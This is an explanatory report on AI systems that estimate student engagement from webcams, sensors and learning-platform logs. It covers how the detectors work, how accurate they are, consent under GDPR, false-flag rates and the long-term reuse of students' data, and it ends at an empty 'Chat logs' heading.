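# Privacy risks of AI systems that track student engagement

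## How software estimates engagement and what it collects

Engagement detection software estimates how involved a student is in learning. It uses recorded signals, such as video of the student's face, sound, eye position, heart rate or brain activity, or the student's clicks and answers in a learning program. It turns this data into a score or a label such as "bored" or "highly engaged". A teacher may read the result on a screen, or the program may use it to change the lesson.

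Using cameras to measure student engagement is an older idea than the current wave of AI products. *Computers 'Read' Students' Faces to Measure Engagement* (Kurtz, 2014), an article in the American newspaper *Education Week*, reported that such cameras were still "rare to nonexistent" in schools. Javier Movellan, a researcher who had co-founded a company to sell expression-reading software, thought schools could start using it. His evidence was a focus group in which cameras and software had classified the expressions of 35 football fans as they watched the Super Bowl. He called privacy "a very important concern" and left it to students and teachers to work out eventually.

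### What engagement means

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of engagement. *Engagement Detection and Its Applications in Learning* (Booth, Bosch and D’Mello, 2023) treats it as an umbrella term and divides it into three parts, following Fredricks and colleagues. Behavioural engagement is taking part, making an effort and keeping at a task. Emotional engagement is how the student feels about the task or the class. Cognitive engagement is mental effort, such as paying attention to a page or choosing a strategy for learning its content.

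A camera can directly observe only behaviour, such as a student writing. It can also record a frown, but people frown when they are confused, when they are concentrating and when the sun is in their eyes. Mental effort may not show at all. In *Multimodal Engagement Analysis from Facial Videos in the Classroom*, Sümer, Goldberg and colleagues do class emotional engagement as observable, because feelings often show, but they leave cognitive engagement out of their study because it mostly doesn't. They also criticise an earlier experiment that labelled students by where they looked, because a student who looks elsewhere, or down at a notebook, may still be listening.

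Estimates of engagement can't be checked against a true value. Booth and colleagues call engagement "latent", meaning that nobody can observe it directly. Students' ratings of their own engagement tend to correlate very weakly with observers' ratings of the same students. Students know what they were thinking, but observers, like software that works from video, have access only to how the students looked.

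### From a face to a score

*Do I Have Your Attention* (Singh, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) presents a webcam dataset called EngageNet and a set of detectors to go with it. The method is a common one.

1. A webcam records the student. Singh and colleagues recorded 127 adults who watched three educational videos, on subjects such as Schrödinger's cat and cryptocurrency, in dormitories, computer labs or wherever else they felt comfortable. The researchers cut the recordings into about 11,300 clips of ten seconds each.
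2. OpenFace, a software toolkit, finds the face in each frame and marks its landmarks, which are reference points on the face.
3. From the landmarks OpenFace computes features, which are numbers that describe gaze, head position and expression. *Engagement Detection with Multi-Task Training in E-Learning Environments* (2022) lists 29 of them for every frame: six for the direction of the two eyes, three for the head's location relative to the camera in millimetres, three for its rotation, and 17 for the strength of separate facial movements, such as a raised brow or a blink, on a scale from 0 to 5.
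4. The software condenses each clip. In the best EngageNet detector it splits the ten seconds into 20 equal segments and keeps, for each segment, the average of every feature and a measure of how much it varied.
5. Three people watch the clips and sort them into four classes. "Not Engaged" covers someone who often glances away and appears disinterested. "Barely Engaged" covers someone who fidgets or hardly opens their eyes, "Engaged" someone who seems to like the content, and "Highly Engaged" someone glued to the screen. The majority decides, and an academic expert settles three-way splits.
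6. A classifier, which is a program that learns from examples, fits the numbers to the labels. It learned from the clips of 90 participants, and the researchers then tested it on 26 others, where the best version matched the human label about two-thirds of the time.

After that, the software computes the same features for each new student, and the classifier assigns the label without human raters.

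The classifier predicts how three observers would label a face. Singh and colleagues also quizzed participants on the videos, and the labels only partly tracked learning. "Highly Engaged" viewers got the most answers right and "Not Engaged" viewers the fewest, but "Barely Engaged" viewers outscored "Engaged" ones. The researchers attribute this to the small number of "Barely Engaged" cases, and they may well be right.

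Human raters don't always agree enough for their judgments to be useful in training a classifier. In *The Wits Intelligent Teaching System* (2021), which describes a lecture-hall detector, raters' direct judgments of engagement were too inconsistent to use, so the researchers wrote rules instead. Under these rules, holding a phone, putting one's head on the desk, or leaning far to one side meant no interest, while writing or raising a hand meant interest.

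Some newer systems need neither landmarks nor a purpose-built classifier. In *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (2026), researchers gave a picture of a student to a general AI model that accepts both images and text, and told it to reply with a number from 0 to 3. They gave yawning or looking away from the screen as an example of a 0, and leaning forward as an example of a 3. The cues are much the same as a decade ago, but anyone with a camera and access to such a model can now produce engagement scores, whether or not the scores are any good.

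Whoever runs the system decides how to use the score. They can display it on a dashboard so teachers can follow changes, use it to trigger alerts, or count it towards a grade or disciplinary record. Booth and colleagues say that nobody should use engagement models for evaluation or any high-stakes decision. Sümer and colleagues also rule out evaluative uses of their own classroom detector, but the software does not enforce either recommendation.

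### Sensor data and session data

Estimating engagement with a webcam starts with sensor data, meaning recordings of the body or voice. The webcam is the cheapest source, and *Enhancing Online Learning by Integrating Biosensors and Multimodal Learning Analytics* (2025), a review, classes it as a "biosensor". The same review covers studies that used brainwave sensors to estimate attention, eye trackers to estimate mental load, and webcams with microphones to detect cheating. In *Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation*, Fragkiadakis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) combined face images with heart rate and movement data from a smartwatch. Their model produces a new attention score every second from the previous ten seconds of data.

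Session data records what a student does in a program. According to *Measurement of student engagement in health professions education*, it typically includes how often a student opened the course, which discussion topics they visited, how many posts they read, how long they spent on each page, and how accurate their answers were. Researchers call detectors that use only this record "sensor-free".

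A program has to record an answer to mark it, so much session data would exist even if nobody cared about engagement, whereas a camera pointed at a student's face during a lesson serves only to measure engagement. Students also can't control every signal equally. Most people can look at a screen when they know a camera is on, but few can control their pulse. Session data is available only where students work in software, so Sümer and colleagues relied on video in ordinary classrooms.

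### The case for using it

Bored students tend to do worse academically, and supporters of engagement-tracking software want to help teachers notice them. Booth and colleagues cite an analysis of 29 studies that found a correlation of −0.24 between boredom and academic success. Teachers cannot watch every student, especially on a video call. EdTech Magazine's *AI as an Extra Set of Eyes* (2026) therefore promotes using the software alongside the teacher's own knowledge and judgment. Digital Promise, an American education organisation, describes a system for one-to-one English lessons that analyses faces and voices, alerts the teacher when a student seems puzzled or disengaged, and suggests ways to draw the student out when the teacher talks too much. Supporters hope that struggling students will get help during the lesson instead of after the test.

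Booth and colleagues review some experimental support for adapting feedback to students' emotions. In iTalk2Learn, children aged 8 to 12 talked aloud as they worked through fraction problems. The software used their speech and session data to estimate whether they were bored, confused or frustrated, and chose its feedback accordingly. In a randomised trial with 77 students, boredom and off-task behaviour were half as common with this feedback as with feedback that ignored emotion. The gain in learning was not statistically significant.

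Eye-Mind Reader used an eye tracker to detect when a reader's mind had wandered, then asked the reader to explain the passage in writing. In the trial, each of 35 readers was paired with another who got the same interruptions at the same points in the text, whether or not the second reader was paying attention. The two groups scored about the same immediately afterwards, but a week later the first group remembered more, by roughly a third of a standard deviation. The evidence for teacher dashboards is thinner. For one such tool, SEAT, it comes from a single teacher with two classes, who said it helped spot students who would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

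The benefits are plausible, and some small trials have found them. But in both randomised trials, they came from the program responding to the student immediately. Neither trial supports storing the score afterwards or passing it to anyone, which is where much of the privacy risk begins. Digital Promise also acknowledges that nobody has comprehensively validated these tools for students with disabilities or for Black and Brown communities, who are among the students a school might most want to help.

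### Why deleting the video is not enough

Developers often respond to privacy concerns by deleting the video. *Can LLMs Reason About Attention?* (Platt, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of this approach at Virginia Tech. The software blurs the faces in a lecture recording, reduces each person to 25 points on the body plus an estimated gaze target, and then deletes the frames. A language model turns the remaining coordinates into a timeline of each student's posture, attention and engagement, and instructors view the results on a web dashboard. The researchers describe the system as privacy-preserving and compliant with FERPA, the American law on education records.

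Deleting classroom footage removes the serious danger of a leak, but it doesn't make the coordinates anonymous. Platt and colleagues cite researchers who re-identified people from skeleton data with 68% accuracy. Altering the movements reduced the accuracy to 8%.

More importantly, the timeline remains. It is inferred data, meaning information about a student that the software derives and the student never supplied. 5Rights Foundation's *An international perspective on data protection for children’s education data* quotes Council of Europe guidelines that count "data that is inferred" as part of a child's education data, along with what children and parents provide themselves. A student who slept badly, is ill or can't stand the teacher has not chosen to tell anyone, but the teacher may find out from a chart of slouching and sleeping. That information can then reach parents or the company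 that runs the software.

### Five risks

A system can avoid some of the following problems and still run into the others, so it helps to keep them apart.

Excess collection means gathering more data than the purpose needs. In *ViBED-Net*, Gothwal, Banerjee and Biswas (2025) improved their detector by feeding it the entire video frame as well as the face. For a student at home, the rest of the frame shows a bedroom or kitchen, perhaps with a sibling in it. It is not always easy to tell whether data is excessive. The dataset that Fragkiadakis and colleagues used contains software's guesses of each student's gender, age and ethnicity. They needed gender and age to check whether the model made larger errors for some groups than for others, though collecting these guesses would otherwise look clearly excessive.

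Wrong inference is the risk that the software labels a student incorrectly. The language model in the Virginia Tech pilot repeatedly labeled students who looked left as distracted, though they could have been looking at a second screen. Errors may also affect some groups more than others. Booth and colleagues note that face-analysis software captures Black and female faces less well, and that engagement measures may not allow for the different gaze patterns of students with attention-deficit disorders.

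Another risk is that cameras and the data they collect are reused for other purposes. In 2014 Movellan said that the software could not tell one person from another. By contrast, the system in *Integrating Attendance Tracking and Emotion Detection for Enhanced Student Engagement* (2026) recognises a student's face, marks the student present, and from then on uses the same camera to infer the student's emotions. Students who accepted a camera for taking the register would find that it also measured their mood. Booth and colleagues worry that schools could use engagement scores to discipline students or rate their teachers.

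Disclosing an inference about a student can do harm even when the inference is correct. Dislike of the teacher is a known cause of boredom, and the teacher is usually the one who sees the dashboard, so a report of boredom could expose that dislike. Disclosure can also involve outright abuse. Booth and colleagues cite as a warning the 2010 "WebcamGate" scandal, in which thousands of webcam and desktop images were taken from students' computers without their knowledge or permission.

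The remaining risk is consent that was not freely given. This matters because schools and companies often cite a signed form as the answer to all the other risks.

### What makes consent valid

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, sets the best-known test. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on that law, lists four conditions in the EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), and consent fails if any one of them is missing:

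- It must be freely given, so that a person can refuse or withdraw without suffering for it.
- It must be specific, with a separate choice for each purpose.
- It must be informed: the person knows who is collecting what, why, and that they can change their mind.
- It must be unambiguous, which requires a clear act. Silence or a pre-ticked box does not count.

Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it. A person must expressly state their consent for sensitive data, such as biometric data, which comes from technical processing of their physical or behavioural traits.

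These conditions are harder to meet in schools than in most places. Students usually have to attend, so those who object to a classroom camera can't stay away from it. The people who ask for consent also give the grades, and even if no teacher would punish a refusal, students can't be sure of that. For online services offered directly to children, the GDPR lets children consent for themselves only from age 16, though countries can lower this to as low as 13. Below that age a parent must consent, but the parent has to deal with the same school.

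A high school in Skellefteå, Sweden, used face recognition to take attendance in a three-week trial with 22 students, according to Biometric Update's *Swedish data protection authority issues first fine for biometrics use under GDPR*. The students and their guardians had consented, as Gaidis recounts in *Case Study of the GDPR Violation by the Skellefteå Municipality School Board*, but the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection still fined the municipality 200,000 kronor, about 20,000 euros. In *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019), the regulator explained that the consent was not valid because of the "clear imbalance" between the students and the school. The GDPR's preamble, reproduced in The DPO Centre's *Recital 43*, warns against relying on consent where there is such an imbalance, particularly when a public authority is asking for it. The Skellefteå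 cameras only took attendance, but the imbalance would have been the same if they had measured attention.

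## How accurate webcam engagement detectors are

Researchers often test webcam engagement detectors on DAiSEE, a public collection of short clips of students watching videos. *DAiSEE* (Gupta, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as the first public dataset of its kind, and more than twenty detectors now have a score on it. The scores have risen a good deal since 2016, but whether a teacher could rely on one of these detectors also depends on the people in the clips, the labels, and how often students are disengaged.

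### The clips and the consent behind them

Gupta and colleagues filmed 112 students (80 male and 32 female) aged 18 to 30, all of whom they describe as Asian. Each student sat at a computer with a webcam and watched two videos, one educational and one recreational, lasting 20 minutes in total. The researchers filmed in six locations, some of them poorly lit, including dorm rooms, a library and crowded labs. They cut the recordings into 12,583 ten-second clips and kept 9,068.

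DAiSEE includes no children, and little engagement-detection research covers them. Radeef, Zaitouny and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Insights and Trends in AI-Based Student Engagement Detection*, reviewed 39 studies and complained that they gave too little detail about participants, especially their ages, and that few dealt with early education. The review excluded studies focused on students with special educational needs.

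Ten workers on CrowdFlower, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched each clip and rated the student's engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration as very low, low, high or very high. The researchers left out a neutral option because people in early trials had picked it whenever they were unsure. Two teams of three psychologists also labelled 1,157 of the clips, and the researchers discarded the ratings of workers who agreed too little with the psychologists. A statistical method then combined the remaining ratings into labels, giving more weight to workers who seemed reliable.

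The finished DAiSEE labels matched the psychologists' labels on 70% of the clips that had both. A detector that reproduced the DAiSEE labels perfectly would therefore disagree with the psychologists on about 30% of the clips. The labels also leave out the students' own accounts of how they felt.

Participants signed a form that let the researchers share the videos with the wider research community, and the researchers deleted the recordings of anyone who declined. They gave each person a three-digit number and kept no record of which number belonged to whom. Gupta and colleagues say this ensures anonymity, but that is an overstatement because the clips show people's faces in high definition. IIT Hyderabad, the Indian university that hosts the collection, displays sample faces on its download page with captions such as "Bored:2".

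This is still better consent than most students get, because the participants were adults and could refuse. Withdrawing later would be much harder, because other researchers have already downloaded copies and nobody has a list linking names to clips. Gupta and colleagues also suggest using the data for advertising, online shopping and spotting early signs of autism, which participants may not have had in mind when they agreed to be filmed watching videos.

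### Why a high score can mean little

The DAiSEE labels are very uneven, as the counts that Gupta and colleagues give show:

| State | Very low | Low | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 61 | 459 | 4,477 | 4,071 |
| Boredom | 3,869 | 2,931 | 1,934 | 334 |
| Confusion | 6,024 | 2,191 | 752 | 101 |
| Frustration | 6,986 | 1,649 | 346 | 87 |

Engagement is high or very high in 94.3% of the clips. The students may have been that interested, but they also knew a camera was recording them, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed how they behaved.

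Most studies report accuracy, which is the share of clips that the software labels the same way as the raters. When Gupta and colleagues merged the four levels into "engaged" and "not engaged", their detector was 94.6% accurate, but a program that labeled every clip "engaged" would score 94.3%.

Detectors score lower when they have to tell all four levels apart. The detector that Gothwal and colleagues published in October 2025 reached 73.43%. *PriorNet* (Vedernikov, May 2026) reported 69.06% and listed earlier results from 48.6% to 67.48%. Vedernikov warns that studies on DAiSEE don't all handle the data the same way, so small differences between their scores may mean nothing.

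These detectors do better than they would by always giving the same answer. *Learner Attentiveness and Engagement Analysis in Online Education Using Computer Vision* (Gogawale, Deshpande and colleagues, 2024) reports that 882 of the 1,784 clips in DAiSEE's standard test set show high engagement, so always answering "high" would score only 49%.

Teachers mostly want to know about the students who are not engaged, and the evidence that detectors can identify them is very thin. The detector of Gothwal and colleagues found one of the four "very low" clips (25%) in the standard test portion and raised no false alarms for that level. It also found 79% of the 84 "low" clips, which is impressive if it holds up. However, a variant with a different component for tracking changes over time found only 13% of the "low" clips and still scored 62% overall. Both variants have been tested on only this dataset.

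Detectors do worse at recognizing confusion and frustration, the states in which a teacher's help would matter most. Li (2026), in *Dimension-Specific Imbalance and an Adaptive Hybrid Label Strategy*, compared eleven models on the DAiSEE dataset, counting a student as confused or frustrated if the label was anything above "very low". The most accurate model found only 10.9% of the confused clips and 14.8% of the frustrated ones. It achieved its accuracy by labeling nearly every clip as not confused and not frustrated, which is usually correct.

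Developers can adjust a model to give rare labels more weight, but it then applies those labels too often. One simple model that Li adjusted this way labeled 62% of the confused clips as confused, but also 62% of the others. None of the eleven models found more than about 55% of the confused or frustrated clips while still labeling most of the rest correctly. Much larger models did no better. Li suspects the data is the problem, since DAiSEE has only about a hundred clips of very high confusion and fewer of very high frustration.

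Li had already chosen the most accurate model and installed it in a live session with ten students before finishing the comparison. Li acknowledges this and now calls average accuracy a misleading guide. *Integrating Attendance Tracking and Emotion Detection for Enhanced Student Engagement* describes a system built on even less evidence. It learned emotions from 154 DAiSEE clips, 34 of which showed frustration, yet its dashboard lets a teacher view a student's emotion history from their profile.

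### New people and new classrooms

A detector may do worse on people who weren't in its training data, so DAiSEE's standard split puts different people in the training and test sets. The test students are still similar in age to the training students and were filmed in the same project. Students in a different country or a physical classroom are a harder test.

Mehdizadeh, Barakati and Fraij (2026), in *AI-Based Classroom Engagement Monitoring*, tested a webcam engagement detector in engineering classes at two private institutions in Kuwait. The model was first trained on AffectNet, a large collection of face pictures from the web, and was about 85% accurate on similar pictures. In the Kuwait classes, its accuracy fell to 67%. After the researchers retrained it on pictures from those classes, its accuracy rose to about 87%, even on students it had not seen before.

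The retrained model also matched what students said about themselves 82% of the time, over 45 moments when the teacher paused the class to ask. This is one of the more encouraging results in the field. To retrain the model, Mehdizadeh and colleagues recorded about ten hours of teaching and labelled the students' faces, with consent and the option to opt out. If detectors need local retraining to work well, a school that wants the higher accuracy has to collect more video of its own students. The researchers had planned to film American classes too, but approval was slow, so they used AffectNet pictures instead. The comparison between the two countries is therefore weak evidence about American classrooms.

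*Context Matters* (2026) describes a system that lists what each student is doing, then has a language model decide whether the student is engaged. Its developers trained it on three lectures from one course and tested it on eight new students in a lecture from another. When people listed the students' actions, 81% of the "disengaged" labels were correct. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general AI model from Google, listed them instead, only 56% were. That version caught 90% of the disengaged stretches but flagged 38% of the engaged ones as disengaged. The developers' own action-recognition model did better than Gemini.

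Judging a whole class may be easier than judging one student. In *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition*, general AI models gave one score to a picture of a whole class. Their agreement with the labels was about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labels came from visible behaviour such as writing, raising a hand or using a phone, so a model could do well by spotting phones and hands. A score for the whole class also reveals much less about any one student.

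Sometimes the software can't find a face. Vedernikov's detector fills the gap with a blank frame so that the model can learn what a missing face tends to mean, and this was the most useful of its three improvements. A face may be missing because the student has turned away, the room is dark, or the face-finding software works badly for that student. The model may learn to treat a missing face as a sign of disengagement, even though Vedernikov doesn't assume that it is one. The students whose faces the software misses most often would then be the most likely to be wrongly marked as disengaged.

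### Whether faces show emotions

Accuracy on DAiSEE measures how often the software agrees with human raters who looked at the same face. If faces don't reliably show what someone feels, the software and the raters can agree and both be wrong.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other researchers, argues that faces are indeed unreliable. It sets four tests for the idea that an expression reveals an emotion:

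- Reliability: people who feel the emotion usually make the expression.
- Specificity: people seldom make it when they feel something else.
- Generalizability: the link holds across different people and cultures.
- Validity: there is independent evidence that the person really felt the emotion.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that the usual facial expressions are not reliable signs of emotion. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, they reviewed more than 1,000 published findings and found that people scowl only about 25% of the time when they are angry. People also scowl when they aren't angry, so software that looked for scowls would miss most anger and mistake some other scowls for it. The way people interpret expressions also varies by culture. Trobriand Islanders, from Papua New Guinea, took the expression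 assumed to show fear as a sign that someone was about to attack.

They also found that people match faces to emotions fairly consistently when given a list to choose from, but much less consistently when they have to name the emotion themselves. The CrowdFlower workers who labeled DAiSEE chose from four listed states, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared idea of what a bored person looks like.

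Later work has not settled the matter. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, the actors made moderately consistent faces only for fear, happiness and surprise, and actors have more practice at this than most people. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* takes the middle position that some emotions, such as fear, anger and joy, come with a facial expression, while others, such as envy and regret, seem to have none of their own. Boredom and confusion appear in neither set of examples.

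Doubts about reading emotions from faces probably apply to engagement too, although Barrett and colleagues concentrated on six emotions (anger, sadness, happiness, disgust, fear and surprise) that don't include it. If a scowl is a poor sign of anger, which has one of the best-known facial expressions, it would be surprising if boredom had a more reliable one. European Union lawmakers cited such doubts when they restricted emotion recognition.

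### Checking detectors against outcomes

A better reply is that a detector doesn't have to read emotions. If certain face and eye movements predict an outcome that matters, such as a test score, the detector is useful whatever the student is feeling. On this view, researchers should check the software against such outcomes instead of asking raters how engaged students look.

Silvan Ortubay, Parra and Madsen (2024) come closest to doing this in *Real-time estimation of overt attention from dynamic features of the face*. Their method relies on the fact that people who are paying attention to the same video tend to move their eyes in the same way at the same time, while distracted people's eyes wander separately. They measured this synchrony by correlating each viewer's eye movements with everyone else's over ten seconds and averaging the results. Madsen, Parra and others had earlier found that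 it predicted test scores.

Measuring synchrony directly requires a group of people who have all watched the same video. Silvan Ortubay and colleagues therefore trained a model to estimate it from ten seconds of one person's face and head movements, which an ordinary webcam can capture. They had about 36 hours of recordings, covering 83 people and 11 educational videos, and trained the model on 20 of those people.

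They report the results as R², the share of the variation in synchrony that the model accounts for. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0.

| Who and what the model was tested on | People | R² | Reduction in average error, compared with guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People from the training group, at moments left out of training | 20 | 0.38 | 30% |
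| New people, same videos | 29 | 0.26 | 15% |
| New people, new videos | 28 | 0.30 | 19% |

This partly answers Barrett and colleagues. The model predicts something measurable without relying on raters' opinions, and it can do so for new people watching new videos. But when the person is new, it leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained. Silvan Ortubay and colleagues think the model relies partly on the facial habits of the people it was trained on, and they expect more training data to help.

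The more serious limit is that the model was tested only against eye movements, not against learning. Synchrony predicts test scores and the model predicts synchrony, but each prediction loses some accuracy. The model also relies mainly on the eyes, so it is largely using eye movements to predict eye movements, and a student can watch the screen while thinking about something else. Even a perfect version of the model wouldn't measure whether a student was bored, confused or upset, so it isn't evidence that detectors sold for that purpose work.

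Researchers can also check detectors against what students say about themselves. Vedernikov tested a detector this way on two small datasets, using weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many cases the software finds with how often its labels are right. The detector scored 0.78 on 15 people who had said during online lectures whether they were focused. It scored 0.515 on 32 people who had rated their own engagement every 40 seconds, which was still better than any earlier result listed.

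*Application of artificial intelligence to measure attention levels in university students* (2026) describes a trial at a Peruvian university in which cameras scored posture, head position and gaze for eight weeks and alerted the teacher when the group's attention seemed to drop. Students in the monitored classes rated their classes livelier and their own attention better than students in ordinary classes did. The trial began with 160 students, but its main comparison covered 122. The researchers did not assign students to groups at random or measure whether anyone learned more.

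### How many flags are false

Even a fairly good detector can produce mostly false flags if students are rarely disengaged. Suppose software scores 30 students every ten seconds during a 45-minute lesson, which makes 8,100 scores. If students are disengaged 10% of the time, and the software catches 80% of those moments and wrongly flags 10% of the others, it will produce 648 correct flags and 729 false ones. These rates are hypothetical and don't describe any particular product.

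| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged | 648 | 162 | 810 |
| Not disengaged | 729 | 6,561 | 7,290 |
| Total | 1,377 | 6,723 | 8,100 |

Of the 1,377 flags, 729 (53%) are false, or about 24 per student in a single lesson. The software's accuracy is 89%, slightly below the 90% that software would reach if it never flagged anyone.

The general formula is

false share of flags = (1 − *p*)*f* / [*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

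where *p* is the share of moments when students are disengaged, *c* is the share of those moments that the software catches, and *f* is the share of the other moments that it wrongly flags. With the same detector, if students are disengaged 5% of the time, 70% of the flags are false. If they are disengaged 30% of the time, 23% are. The software is mostly wrong about an attentive class and mostly right about a bored one, so a school can't judge it from an accuracy figure that somebody measured elsewhere.

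Averaging results over several minutes or across a whole class cancels out many random errors. The Kuwaiti system summarises its results every five minutes, and the Peruvian one alerts the teacher only about the group. But averaging doesn't correct errors that keep happening to the same student, such as one who looks down to write or whose disability affects their gaze, and these errors accumulate in the student's record.

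### Products for sale

Companies were selling this kind of software before there was much public data to test it on. Gupta and colleagues tried several products, including Emotient, Sightcorp and Affectiva's Affdex, and found that they performed far below a satisfactory level on realistic video. Affdex rated people as attentive when their eyes were closed or they were looking away from the screen. In one clip it rated a student as fully engaged when psychologists had judged the student disengaged, and in another it showed no engagement for a student they had judged engaged. These examples are a poor guide to what such software can do now, because Gupta and colleagues picked the clips as illustrations, give no error rate, and ran their tests about nine years ago.

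Apple bought Emotient in 2016, and Smart Eye, a Swedish maker of driver-monitoring systems, bought Affectiva in 2021. Companies remained interested in classroom uses after those sales. In 2022 Intel was working with Classroom Technologies, which sold a virtual classroom built on Zoom, on software meant to detect whether students were bored, distracted or confused.

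## Inferring boredom and confusion from clicks and answers

ASSISTments is a free online platform that American schools use for mathematics homework and classwork. Students type in answers, find out at once whether they are right, and can ask for hints. On some problems, a wrong answer brings up a series of smaller steps, called scaffolding, that lead to the solution. The platform logs each answer and hint request, with the time. Ryan Baker, Jaclyn Ocumpaugh and colleagues used these logs to build some of the best-known "sensor-free" detectors, which estimate whether a student is bored, confused, frustrated or concentrating.

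### From classroom observation to a label

People have to watch some students to train the software, although the finished version doesn't look at students. An observer visits a class using ASSISTments and watches the students one at a time, in an order fixed beforehand so that the noisiest don't get all the attention. The observer watches each student for up to 20 seconds, preferably out of the corner of the eye so that the student doesn't notice, and writes down the first state they see. They can judge by the student's face, posture, remarks to neighbours and work on the screen.

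Researchers then match each observation to what the student did in the program during the preceding 20 seconds. They turn those actions into features, such as how long the student took to respond, how many hints they requested and how many wrong answers they gave in a row. As with video, a classifier learns which features tend to go with each state. It can label students nobody observed, including those who used the platform years earlier.

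The doubts about reading emotions from faces still apply here, because the observers relied partly on faces. The log is also ambiguous, since a two-minute pause followed by a wrong answer could come from a student who was confused or one who went to sharpen a pencil.

### How well the detectors work

Researchers usually report a measure called A′ (pronounced "A prime"). Take one moment when an observer judged a student bored and one when the observer did not. A′ is the probability that the detector gives the bored moment the higher boredom score. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Pardos, Baker and colleagues (2013), in *Affective States and State Tests*, gave these values for ASSISTments:

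| What the detector looks for | A′ |
|---|---|
| Boredom | 0.63 |
| Engaged concentration | 0.68 |
| Frustration | 0.68 |
| Confusion | 0.74 |
| Gaming the system | 0.80 |
| Off-task behaviour | 0.82 |

"Gaming the system" means getting through problems without learning, for example by clicking through the hints until the answer appears. The detectors were better at identifying behaviour than feelings, probably because rapid clicking and long pauses show up directly in a log.

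A score of 0.63 for boredom is better than guessing but too low for judging individual students. Suppose the detector's scores for bored and other moments follow two bell curves of equal width, and a school sets the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 20% of the moments when students aren't bored. The detector would then catch only about 36% of the moments when they are bored. If students are bored 10% of the time, about 83% of the flags would be false.

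Botelho, Baker and Heffernan wrote in *Improving Sensor-Free Affect Detection Using Deep Learning* (2017) that earlier sensor-free detectors were generally not good enough to justify stepping in during a lesson. They reported significant gains from neural networks that account for the order of a student's actions.

*DASKT* (2025) presents a model that estimates students' emotions as part of predicting what they know. Its developers tested it without new observations, by running it on ASSISTments records from 2012 and comparing the results with those of an older detector built from logs and classroom observations. The two agreed on 80% of exercises for boredom, 78% for frustration, 75% for concentration and 73% for confusion, but this agreement doesn't show that either is right.

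### Urban, suburban and rural students

A detector that works in one school may fail in another. In *Population validity for educational data mining models*, Ocumpaugh, Baker and colleagues (2014) trained detectors of the four states on urban, suburban and rural students who used ASSISTments in the northeastern United States. Detectors trained mainly on one group did not carry over to the others. Training on all three groups together helped but did not solve the problem. The detectors carried over better between urban and suburban students than to rural students.

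The students were all middle schoolers in the same region, using the same mathematics program. Rural students may have used the program differently or shown boredom in ways the observers interpreted differently. Either way, a company that tests its detector only in city schools can't assume it will work in rural ones.

Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) got more encouraging results in a much larger study, using a full school year of data from 69,174 students on another online mathematics platform. They grouped the students by demographics and by how they used the platform. Detectors trained on one group worked about as well on the others, and training a separate detector for each group helped only slightly.

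But a detector that works equally well for everyone may still be inaccurate. In *Time to Scale* (2019), Hutt, Grafsgaard and D'Mello tested detectors of 18 emotional states on the same number of students from the same platform, Algebra Nation. The correlations between the detectors' estimates and the students' own reports ranged from 0.08 for surprise to 0.34 for happiness and averaged 0.25. A school using these detectors might treat its rural students fairly and still misjudge most of its students much of the time.

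### Predictions years later

Even weak estimates can be informative when there are thousands of them per student. Pardos and colleagues ran their detectors on two years of ASSISTments logs and compared the results with the state mathematics test scores of 1,393 eighth-grade students. Students who seemed bored while solving problems tended to score lower, but those who seemed bored during scaffolding tended to score higher, perhaps because they didn't need the help. A model that combined emotions, behaviour and performance in the program had a correlation of 0.77 with the test scores, though much of that probably came from performance, since students who get their mathematics homework right can be expected to do well in mathematics tests.

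In *Predicting College Enrollment from Student Interaction with an Intelligent Tutoring System in Middle School* (2013), San Pedro, Baker and colleagues used logs from 3,747 students in New England to predict which of them later went to college. Given one student who went and one who didn't, their model correctly identified which was which 68.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. San Pedro and colleagues hoped that such predictions would give teachers and counsellors something to act on. A teacher can do more about a student's boredom in seventh grade than about their family's income.

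*Incorporating Features Learned by an Enhanced Deep Knowledge Tracing Model* (2018) used ASSISTments records to try to predict whether former students would take jobs in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Each student's profile had 11 attributes. Four were the student's average levels of boredom, confusion, frustration and concentration, and three more covered carelessness, gaming the system and going off task. The students had used the platform in middle school in the mid-2000s, so estimates of their boredom at about age 13 were still in use more than a decade later.

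These studies have a reasonable scientific purpose, and learning which early habits matter requires following students for years. But somebody has to keep the logs for all that time, along with enough identifying information to match each student to a college or employment record. The longer the records exist, the more likely they are to be leaked or put to a new use. A prediction with a 68.6% success rate would be a poor reason for a counsellor to steer a 13-year-old away from college, and the student might never learn that it had played a part.

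Old logs can also be used to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the platform collected them. *DASKT* applied a 2025 method to 2012 records. No privacy notice in 2012 could have described that method to students or parents. Deleting the boredom scores isn't enough if the school keeps the clicks, because anyone with the clicks can calculate new scores.

The new questions can also be about things other than emotions, such as reading ability. MATHia is a mathematics program that adapts to each student. Almoubayyed, Fancsali and Ritter (2023), in *Generalizing predictive models of reading ability in adaptive mathematics software*, discuss earlier findings that some of the work students do early in MATHia is unusually closely related to their English test scores. They suggest that this work could serve as a built-in test of reading ability. This could help a struggling reader get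 support sooner, but a family who agreed to mathematics software may have unknowingly agreed to a reading assessment.

### Chat logs

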